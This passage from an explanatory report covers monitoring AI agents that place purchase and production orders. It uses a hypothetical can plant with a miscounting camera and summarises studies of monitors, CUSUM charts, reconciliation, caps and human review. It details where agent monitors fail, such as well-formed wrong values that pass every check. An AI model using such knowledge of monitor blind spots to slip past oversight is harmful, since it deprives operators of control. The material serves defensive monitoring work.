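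Two further checks recalculate the agent's stated total from the results it received and confirm that it made every call the task required. On 120 new runs, they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 successful runs. They suit tasks, such as many purchase orders, that have a known list of steps and a total that a program can recalculate.

The same checks can help an agent recover. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and told it which check had failed. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from that point. But when the tool was broken, a new attempt fetched the same broken result, as in Tao and Yin's experiment.

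*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that derives rules of this kind from successful runs or public data. It may learn that a price is always positive, that an order's status is always one of a few words, or that one figure always equals another. The program checks what a tool returns but not what the tool changes in the records. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could try, but the agent can ignore the note.

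Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the notes on tasks where tools returned wrong results without an error message:

| Test | Completed without notes | Completed with notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToolMaze, four models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, a fifth model | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Simulated shop, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Simulated shop, total that does not add up | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
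| AppWorld | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The notes helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. In the shop test with wrong totals, adding notes made nine failing runs succeed and nine successful runs fail. In a separate experiment, notes without the list of alternative tools did no better than no notes, and restoring the list raised the completion rate by 11 percentage points. An agent that has only one source of stock figures may therefore gain little from a warning about that source.

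Most of these tests used faults that the researchers' rules could express. In a harder test, someone who had not seen the rules created faults modelled on the kinds of incident in Wu's log. With one of the two models tested, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text. The agent passed on the wrong value in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two-thirds of those runs still counted as successful, so a company that measured only completed tasks would have missed these errors.

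The rules had a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per tool result on ordinary tasks. Because each run contains many results, false notes appeared in 14 of 114 fault-free runs, or about 12%. A vendor's false-alarm rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know whether it is per result, per run or per day.

### Internal states and the last-step rule

A company that hosts its own model can also monitor the model's internal states, the numbers it computes before choosing each action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far these states lie from those in successful runs. With $d$ numbers per state $h_t$, and their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over successful runs, the distance at step $t$ is

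$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

A run's score is its largest distance at any step. In 660 simulated airline and retail tasks, this score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the steps gave 0.72, and a language model that judged the transcript gave 0.43, below chance.

The internal states add some information, but part of the 0.79 AUROC comes from run length, which alone distinguishes many failed runs from successful ones. The AUROC fell to 0.68 after Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length. It was 0.62 in another comparison, which excluded failed runs with a tool error. The agent was a small model that succeeded in only 64 of the 660 runs, so the results may not apply to a capable agent that rarely fails.

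Some monitors also try to identify the step at which a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif compared them with a rule that always names the last step without reading anything. On three sets of runs where agents mostly gave up, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every method they tested on them. It succeeded mostly because of how the runs were labeled. When an agent stops, there may be no wrong action to label, so the labels place the failure at the step where it gave up.

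The researchers replayed 596 failed runs to find real turning points, meaning steps after which the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 runs, or 11%, had one. On failures with a confirmed turning point, the last-step rule's performance fell to near chance.

High scores for naming the faulty step therefore need a comparison with such a rule. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the difference:

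$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

On one widely used benchmark, the best published method is right 52% of the time, 36 points more than a rule that always names the first step (16%). On the runs where always naming the last step is right 96% of the time, a method that scored 90% would be 6 points worse than that rule, even though 90% is much higher than 52%. In practice, a company with a surplus like the one in the can case would want to find the first unnecessary production order, but a tool that had learned to point to the end of a run would show it the most recent one.

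### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs are bad, and a monitor catches 80% of them while also flagging 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 80 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good runs, so only 80 of its 575 alarms are real:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 14\%$$

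For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% while still catching 80% of bad runs.

Published monitors also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif report that when their monitor is allowed to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms are real if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are real if 1% fail. Half of the alarms from Advani's transcript detector were real in a test where about 7% of runs were false successes. If 1% of runs had been false successes, about 12% of the alarms would have been real.

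Alarms are much more reliable when they come from checks that almost never flag a good run. Dubey's check on the form of tool results flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate on similar runs is below about 0.16%, with 95% confidence. If 1% of runs had corrupted content and the check caught 46% of them, at least 74% of its alarms would be real. It would still miss more than half of the corrupted runs, so a company might use it to stop the agent automatically and use a more sensitive monitor to select other runs for human review.

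A low share of real alarms is acceptable if failures are expensive enough. At 50 dollars per human check, reviewing all 575 alarms costs 28,750 dollars, or about 360 dollars for each bad run found. That is worth paying if a bad run costs 40,000 dollars, as in the earlier example, but not if it costs 100. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the bad runs they check. With six false alarms for every real one, they may stop looking closely. A reviewer will also approve a bad order if they check it against the same wrong stock figure the agent used.

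### Why a believable stock count escapes

In the hypothetical can plant, a wrong count could pass all of these monitors. The counting system misses 60% of the cans but still reports a positive whole number in the right field, so the checks on tool results find nothing wrong. The agent subtracts that number from the target correctly, so a program that recalculates the order gets the same answer. The agent also uses its usual tools and follows its usual steps of reading the stock, working out the gap and placing an order.

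A monitor that checks for loops might detect the repeated orders if they all happened in one run. But if the agent starts a new run each time it checks the stock, each run contains only one order. A monitor that scores runs separately, as the monitors in these studies do, would classify every run as normal.

A batch test on the recorded production could fail because the plant keeps making cans until it has recorded 40,000, as on any other day. The surplus production brings the recorded figure back to normal, so a monitor that compares this figure with past days detects no change. The change is visible only in other data, such as the camera's pictures or the size of the orders.

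Other wrong stock figures are easier to detect. The table shows how the test results apply to some examples, provided the company has connected the right monitor to the right data.

| Wrong stock figure | Monitor most likely to catch it | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| An error page, a blank or a negative number | Check on tool results | The form or range is impossible |
| Weights in grams where the agent expects kilograms | Distance score or batch test | Values are a thousand times larger than before |
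| A low count from a camera that suddenly rejects most cans | Batch test on the camera's output | The share of rejected cans jumps |
| A total that the agent added up wrongly | Recalculation from tool results | The figures do not add up |
| A record of 40,000 cans when the plant made 100,000 | None of these | The value, form and steps are all normal |

Dubey also concludes that a monitor can't detect wrong but well-formed numbers in general from the record of a run and needs an outside reference. For a stock count, that reference is a second figure for the same cans that doesn't come from the same camera.

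## Checks on orders, stock and money outside the agent

A second figure for the same cans is useful only if its errors have a different cause from the agent's. Suppose the true number of cans is $N$. The agent's figure is $N + e_1$ and the second figure is $N + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors. The difference between the figures is

$$(N + e_1) - (N + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Comparing the agent's count with one from an accurate counter elsewhere gives a difference close to the agent's whole error. If both counts come from the same camera, their errors are equal and the difference is zero, however wrong the agent's count is.

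A company can cause an error on purpose to test whether a check is independent. In the invented can plant, an operator could cover the camera for a minute and see whether the check's figure drops as well. If it does, the check can't catch a camera fault. This test also finds checks that do nothing, such as the 67 empty ones in Wu's system.

Separate equipment can still make the same errors. Two cameras whose recognition software was trained on the same pictures could both miss a festive label. In Project Vend, the supervising agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

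### Reconciling quantities

A plant can reconcile its cans with a simple balance:

$$\text{cans made} = \text{cans shipped} + \text{change in stock} + \text{cans scrapped}$$

Whether the balance exposes an error depends on where each number comes from. In the invented plant, which ships 40,000 cans a day and makes 100,000 because its counter misses 60% of them, the balance for one day could look like this (with no scrap):

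| Source of the figures | Made | Shipped | Change in stock | Unexplained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty counter for production and stock | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Filling machine for production, faulty counter for stock | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Filling machine for production, hand count for stock | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

The balance appears to close when it relies only on the faulty counter. It also closes when every figure is accurate, because no cans are missing and the surplus is in the warehouse. A gap appears only when the faulty figure is combined with accurate ones, so the comparison has to include the figure the agent uses. If the company reconciles only accurate figures, someone also has to ask why stock grew by 60,000 when the plan was no growth.

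Most plants have several independent records of production. The supplier's invoices show how many empty cans the plant bought, and the filling machine shows how many it filled. The three-way match described earlier compares the order, receipt and invoice for the empties, but doesn't compare them with the number of finished cans the agent recorded.

Small gaps are normal, because some cans are still on the conveyor at midnight and others get crushed. The company therefore needs a tolerance based on past gaps, say 1,000 cans.

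A physical count is the most direct check on stock, but few companies can count everything often. They can count one product more frequently, especially after a label change. The people counting should not see the recorded figure first, since it could influence their count. Correcting the record does not fix the fault that made it wrong. If the plant found 420,000 surplus cans after a week and entered the true figure, the agent would stop ordering for ten and a half days while the surplus sold. The gap between recorded and actual stock would then reopen if nobody had fixed the counter.

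Another check compares spending on materials and energy with sales revenue. At the prices used earlier, each can sells for 1.20 dollars and takes 30 cents of materials and energy, so spending is normally 25% of revenue. When the plant makes 100,000 cans but sells only 40,000, the share rises to 62.5%. A camera fault is unlikely to affect bank records, because they come from outside the plant's stock system. Bank records can be slow, though, because a supplier that allows 30 days for payment delays the signal by a month.

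### A second forecast and advance notice

A simple forecast can catch an excessive order even if it is less accurate than the agent's own. The plant could average the dock's shipments for the same weekday over the past four weeks and flag any day when orders exceed that average by more than 25%. The average might easily be wrong by 10%, but the faulty orders are 150% too high.

The forecast must not use the plant's own past production orders, because a four-day average of them would rise to 100,000 within four days of the fault. The comparison would then show nothing unusual.

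When the company itself makes a change, advance notice is better than detecting a fault afterwards. Before a new label goes onto the line, a named person could run 100 hand-counted cans with that label past the counter. If the counter records only about 40, the plant has found the fault in minutes, before making any surplus. The print order for the new labels could trigger the test automatically, so that nobody has to remember it. The plant can also require its suppliers to announce changes in pack size or units.

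### Control charts

Fixed tolerances miss small, persistent errors. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement departs from its normal behaviour. The classic version, the Shewhart chart, has a centre line at the normal mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside the limits by chance.

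The Shewhart chart judges each reading separately, so a small lasting shift can stay inside the limits for weeks. The CUSUM method, which Dubey applied to the steps of an agent's run, adds up the excess instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, $\mu$ is the normal mean and $k$ is the allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. A second sum of the same form detects downward shifts.

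Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that $k$ should be half the shift the company wants to detect, because this gives the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate. For a shift of one standard deviation, $k$ is 0.5 standard deviations. After such a shift, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading, so with $h = 5$ it triggers the alarm after about ten readings.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact averages for a two-sided chart with these settings:

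| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings until alarm, three-sigma chart | Readings until alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, with slightly fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is faster for shifts of three or more standard deviations, so companies often run both. In the chapter's worked example, the mean of a process with a standard deviation of 5 rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading. None of the next eight readings falls outside the three-sigma limits, but CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth.

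These charts come from manufacturing, but a description of ISO's *Control charts*, a standard for the CUSUM method, lists business indicators among their uses. The can plant could chart each day's production orders minus the dock's shipments. If this difference normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 4,000 cans, the fault that misses 60% of cans would shift it by 60,000, or 15 standard deviations, and either chart would raise an alarm on the first day.

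A milder fault shows why the choice of chart matters. If the counter misses one can in eleven, the plant makes 44,000 cans a day and the surplus is 4,000, or one standard deviation. The three-sigma chart would take about 44 days on average to detect this, and by then the plant would have 176,000 surplus cans. CUSUM would take about 10 days, and the surplus would reach 42,000 cans.

### Seasons and correlated readings

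The averages in the table assume that the mean is constant until the fault and that each reading is independent of the last. Business data often break both assumptions.

Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, applied CUSUM to calls received by a French insurer. Whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97% of the variance in daily calls. They warn that leaving a seasonal swing out of the expected number of calls can exaggerate or hide a real change. If a drinks maker's production figures aren't adjusted for the season, for example, a chart of them could raise an alarm every summer.

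Charting orders minus shipments removes much of the effect of changing demand, because both rise when people drink more. Another remedy is to chart forecast errors instead of the raw data, as *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) does. If the forecast includes the summer peak, the chart shows only the unexpected part of a rise.

Correlation between readings is harder to handle. In *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain that readings become correlated when a company takes them faster than its process recovers from a disturbance. A late lorry, for example, could affect six hourly readings in a row. A CUSUM chart then adds up the same disturbance six times, so false alarms come more often than the table shows.

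Charting forecast errors can remove the correlation between days, but the forecast may adapt to the fault. Suppose 80% of each day's deviation normally carries over to the next, and the forecast allows for this. After a lasting shift of 4,000 cans, the first forecast error averages 4,000 but each later one averages only 800, so the shift is easiest to detect on the first day.

Larsen and colleagues set the alarm threshold by simulating the correlated process, which gives a realistic false-alarm rate. A company with good records can more simply run the chart on last year's data. If the chart raises thirty alarms in a year with no known faults, the threshold is too low, regardless of the textbook average.

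### Checking a random sample

A company can also have people check a random sample of decisions. If a share $p$ of them are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of items are wrong, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For an error rate $p$, the same chance requires roughly $3/p$ checks, so rare errors need many more checks than common ones. If the counter misses 60% of festive cans, checking four of them has a 97% chance of revealing the fault.

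The formula applies to errors spread evenly through the sampled group, but errors on unfamiliar input tend to be concentrated. Suppose the company places 1,000 orders a day, including one for the can line, and a reviewer checks ten at random each day. The reviewer would take 100 days on average to reach the can order, even though it is wrong every day. It makes more sense to check every first order after a known change, a large share of expensive orders, and a random sample of the rest.

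*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends a similar combination of sampling and risk-based tiers. The idea comes from network security, where companies may log only one data packet in a thousand. That works for attacks that generate a lot of traffic, but such a sample could easily miss a single wrong order for a year's supply of cans.

### Limits that reduce the loss before detection

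Checks take time to work, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. Kaffes points out in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an article for Columbia University's engineering school, that an agent's actions can't always be undone and that people may need hours or days to notice a mistake. A limit on the agent's actions reduces the damage during that time.

The most obvious limit, a cap on the size of each order, would fail in the can plant. The plant first makes 40,000 cans, then replaces the 24,000 that the counter missed, then the 14,400 missed from that batch, and so on. A cap of 50,000 cans per order would block none of these orders, which add up to 100,000 cans.

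A cap of 50,000 cans per day would put the second order on hold before the plant had any surplus, because the two orders of 40,000 and 24,000 cans total 64,000. A reviewer then has to decide whether to release the order. They will approve it if they check the agent's record, which shows 24,000 cans too few, but not if they check the filling machine's counter.

If the software simply reduces orders to fit the cap and nobody looks, the cap still limits the loss:

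$$\text{loss} \le c \times (Q - d) \times T$$

Here $Q$ is the daily cap and, as before, $c$ is the loss per surplus can, $d$ the daily need and $T$ the delay in days. At 10 cents a can, a cap of 50,000 cans reduces the loss from 6,000 dollars a day to 1,000. The agent would also hit the cap every day, because the counter would record only 20,000 new cans against 40,000 shipped. A company should treat repeated attempts to exceed a cap as an alarm.

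A fixed cap needs adjusting with the seasons. The plant could instead limit production over seven days to 125% of what the dock shipped in the same period, plus any planned increase in stock. In the can case, this would allow all 100,000 cans on the first day and stop the line on the second, leaving 70,000 surplus cans.

Delaying release gives slower checks time to finish. The plant could release the day's first order for a product immediately but hold any repeat order overnight, until it has reconciled the day's quantities. A day's delay is more useful for purchases, because a company can cancel an unsent order for free, but a supplier may charge for one it has started to fill.

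An automatic stop also needs a fallback, because a plant that makes nothing soon loses sales. The can plant could switch to a fixed rule of making whatever the dock shipped the day before. The company should test this fallback in advance, since Knight Capital increased its losses by returning to old code. After a restart, the company can make the CUSUM chart more sensitive by starting the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 readings, but false alarms come every 430 readings instead of every 465.

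Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who would have companies constrain agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that constraints alone assume a company can predict the failures. This objection is fair for limits on which tools an agent may use, but weaker for a cap on daily orders, because the plant can know that 100,000 cans is too many without foreseeing a festive label.

*Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) warns that failures can arise between organisations' agents, where no single organisation's controls apply. If the can supplier also uses an agent, that agent may enlarge the false orders before the plant notices anything. Sending the dock's shipment figures with each order would give the supplier an independent number to check the order against.

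### The checks applied to the can plant

The table shows when each check would raise an alarm for the severe fault, which misses 60% of cans, and the mild one, which misses one in eleven. Each fault begins on the morning of day 1, daily checks run in the evening, and the surplus stops growing once a check raises an alarm. The checks use the tolerances and caps given above.

| Check | Severe fault: alarm | Surplus cans | Mild fault: alarm | Surplus cans |
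|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hand-counted test of the new label | Before day 1 | 0 | Before day 1 | 0 |
| Overnight hold on repeat orders, with daily balance | Day 1 | 0 | Day 1 | 0 |
| Daily cap that holds the excess order | Day 1 | 0 | None | Keeps growing |
| Daily balance using the filling machine | Day 1 | 60,000 | Day 1 | 4,000 |
| Second forecast from shipments | Day 1 | 60,000 | None | Keeps growing |
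| CUSUM chart | Day 1 | 60,000 | About day 10 | 42,000 |
| Three-sigma chart | Day 1 | 60,000 | About day 44 | 176,000 |
| Seven-day production limit | Day 2 | 70,000 | None | Keeps growing |
| Weekly hand count | Day 7 | 420,000 | Day 7 | 28,000 |
| Monthly comparison of ledger and agent's record | Day 30 | 1,800,000 | Day 30 | 120,000 |
| Random review of 10 in 1,000 orders | About day 100 | 6,000,000 | About day 100 | 400,000 |
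| Cap on each order | None | Keeps growing | None | Keeps growing |
| Daily balance using only the faulty counter | None | Keeps growing | None | Keeps growing |

The largest figures assume unlimited warehouse space, but in practice the warehouse would fill up and someone would notice. The rows with no surplus assume that a person or program uses an accurate figure when deciding whether to release a held order.

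Almost any independent daily check catches the severe fault on the first day. The mild fault stays below the caps, but it costs only 400 dollars a day, so the plant can afford to wait ten days for a CUSUM alarm. The daily balance detects both faults immediately because it compares two counts of the same cans, whereas the charts have to separate the surplus from ordinary variation in orders.

### How much checking an agent needs

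A company with thousands of products can't apply every check to every order. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that remembers earlier sessions and chooses its own tools needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure. The report also recommends automatic checks before an action, during it and across several steps, which can stop the agent or call a person.

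Some steps of an order are easier to reverse than others. The plant can change a draft at no cost and cancel a production order until it fills the cans. The Partnership on AI lists financial transactions and sent communications as irreversible, which would include a payment and probably a purchase order. The strictest checks therefore belong just before the company sends a purchase order or a payment.

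Stakes are harder to judge one action at a time. The plant's second order, for 24,000 cans, would lose at most 2,400 dollars, so the decision looks low-stakes. Repeated every day for a month, the same misreading costs 180,000 dollars. A better measure is the loss that could build up before the next independent check, so a company can lower the stakes by checking more often.

The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that badly adjusted monitors may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures. Srikumar, who also worked on the Partnership's report, and Nguyen add that recording every model call and tool call is impractical for a busy bank. They describe how Anthropic runs a light check on all traffic to its models and a heavier check only on the small share that looks risky. This cut the extra computing needed for its safety filter from 23%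 to about 1%.

*The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from the Partnership on AI, finds that the software frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently produce the records needed for monitoring. Checks on stock and money don't need those records, because they use dock scans, machine counters and bank statements, which don't come from the agent. The company still needs the agent's records afterwards to find out why the agent placed the orders.

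### False alarms, lost speed and inattentive reviewers

A large company would get many false alarms even from good charts. With 500 products, each on its own CUSUM chart with one reading a day, it would get about one false alarm a day, which is affordable at 50 dollars per human check. With 5,000 products, it would get eleven a day. Raising $h$ from 5 to 6 is worthwhile for most products because it cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds, although a shift of one standard deviation then takes 12.4 readings to detect instead of 10.4.

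A limit on production can cost more than the fault it guards against. Suppose a sunny week raises real demand from 40,000 cans a day to 60,000, and the daily cap holds production at 50,000. Once its stock runs out, the plant loses 10,000 sales a day. At 90 cents a can after materials and energy, that is $9,000 a day, compared with $6,000 for the severe fault. A limit tied to shipments avoids most of this loss because shipments rise with real demand but not with a miscount. A fixed cap is safer only if someone can review a held order quickly.

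Human review depends on reviewers staying attentive. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. They also say that reviewing every action would remove much of the agent's value, and that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it.

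Passi and Singh studied scientists testing agents in a computational biology lab, so their work doesn't measure how often a purchasing manager would approve a bad order. Evidence from network security supports the same conclusion but is also indirect. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals.

Inattention weakens the sampling rule in a way that a company can calculate. If reviewers recognise only a share $q$ of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one becomes

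$$1 - (1-pq)^n$$

If 1% of orders are wrong and reviewers recognise half of the errors they see, checking 300 orders gives a 78% chance of catching at least one error, compared with 95% if they recognised every error. Reaching 95% would take about 600 checks.

A company can measure $q$ by adding known wrong orders to the review queue and blocking their release. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, $q$ is roughly 0.6. The planted orders also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. It also helps if reviewers estimate the right order from the dock's shipments before they see the agent's figure. This takes longer, which is a reason to send them fewer orders.

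Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find, which Starbucks' baristas lacked. Passi and Singh recommend giving reviewers time, training, authority and expertise, and warn that they may otherwise be blamed for failures they could not prevent. For severe faults, an automatic stop is the best protection against inattention because it works when nobody is watching.

### Legal duties and who pays

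No general law requires a company to monitor an agent that orders stock. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Srikumar and Nguyen note that it requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. But that category covers only safety components of certain regulated products and a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The list doesn't include ordinary stock ordering.

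An ordering agent could still come under the high-risk rules through its other tasks. For example, if a production scheduler also assigned shifts according to workers' individual behaviour, it would fall under the Act's employment category. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The company using it must monitor its operation, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also requires the system to be designed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

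American law gives listed companies a more relevant duty, although it doesn't mention AI. The Securities Exchange Act requires them to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that transactions follow management's authorisation and that the company compares recorded assets with the actual assets "at reasonable intervals" and acts on any differences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, which an outside auditor must also examine at larger companies.

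These rules would require a listed drinks maker to count its stock, but not to check whether it needed that stock. The authorisation rule may be more useful. If management has set a written daily limit for the agent, any order above it is unauthorised. Without a limit, it is hard to say what management authorised. Share brokers face a stricter duty under the SEC's market access rule, which requires controls that block orders above preset financial thresholds. The SEC accused Knight Capital of breaking this rule.

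A company that suffers a loss may recover little of it from its vendor. The Foley & Lardner article on Mondaq warns that, besides the liability caps described earlier, contracts often exclude consequential damages, the indirect losses that follow from a failure. Such a clause may bar claims for surplus stock, downtime and lost production, even for amounts below the cap. The firm advises manufacturers to negotiate higher caps and exceptions to these exclusions, and to write the agent's limits on order value and volume into the contract. Law firms earn money from such negotiations, but a buyer can easily check its own contract for these exclusions.

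The manufacturer also has to show what caused the loss. The fault could lie in the model, the data, the configuration or the lack of supervision, and a different party may be responsible for each. Foley & Lardner therefore recommends a contractual right to the agent's decision logs and to the vendor's help with audits. Independent counts strengthen the manufacturer's claim. If the filling machine's count matched the camera's until the day the festive label arrived, the manufacturer can date the fault and show that it began with the count, although the vendor may reply that nobody told it about the label.
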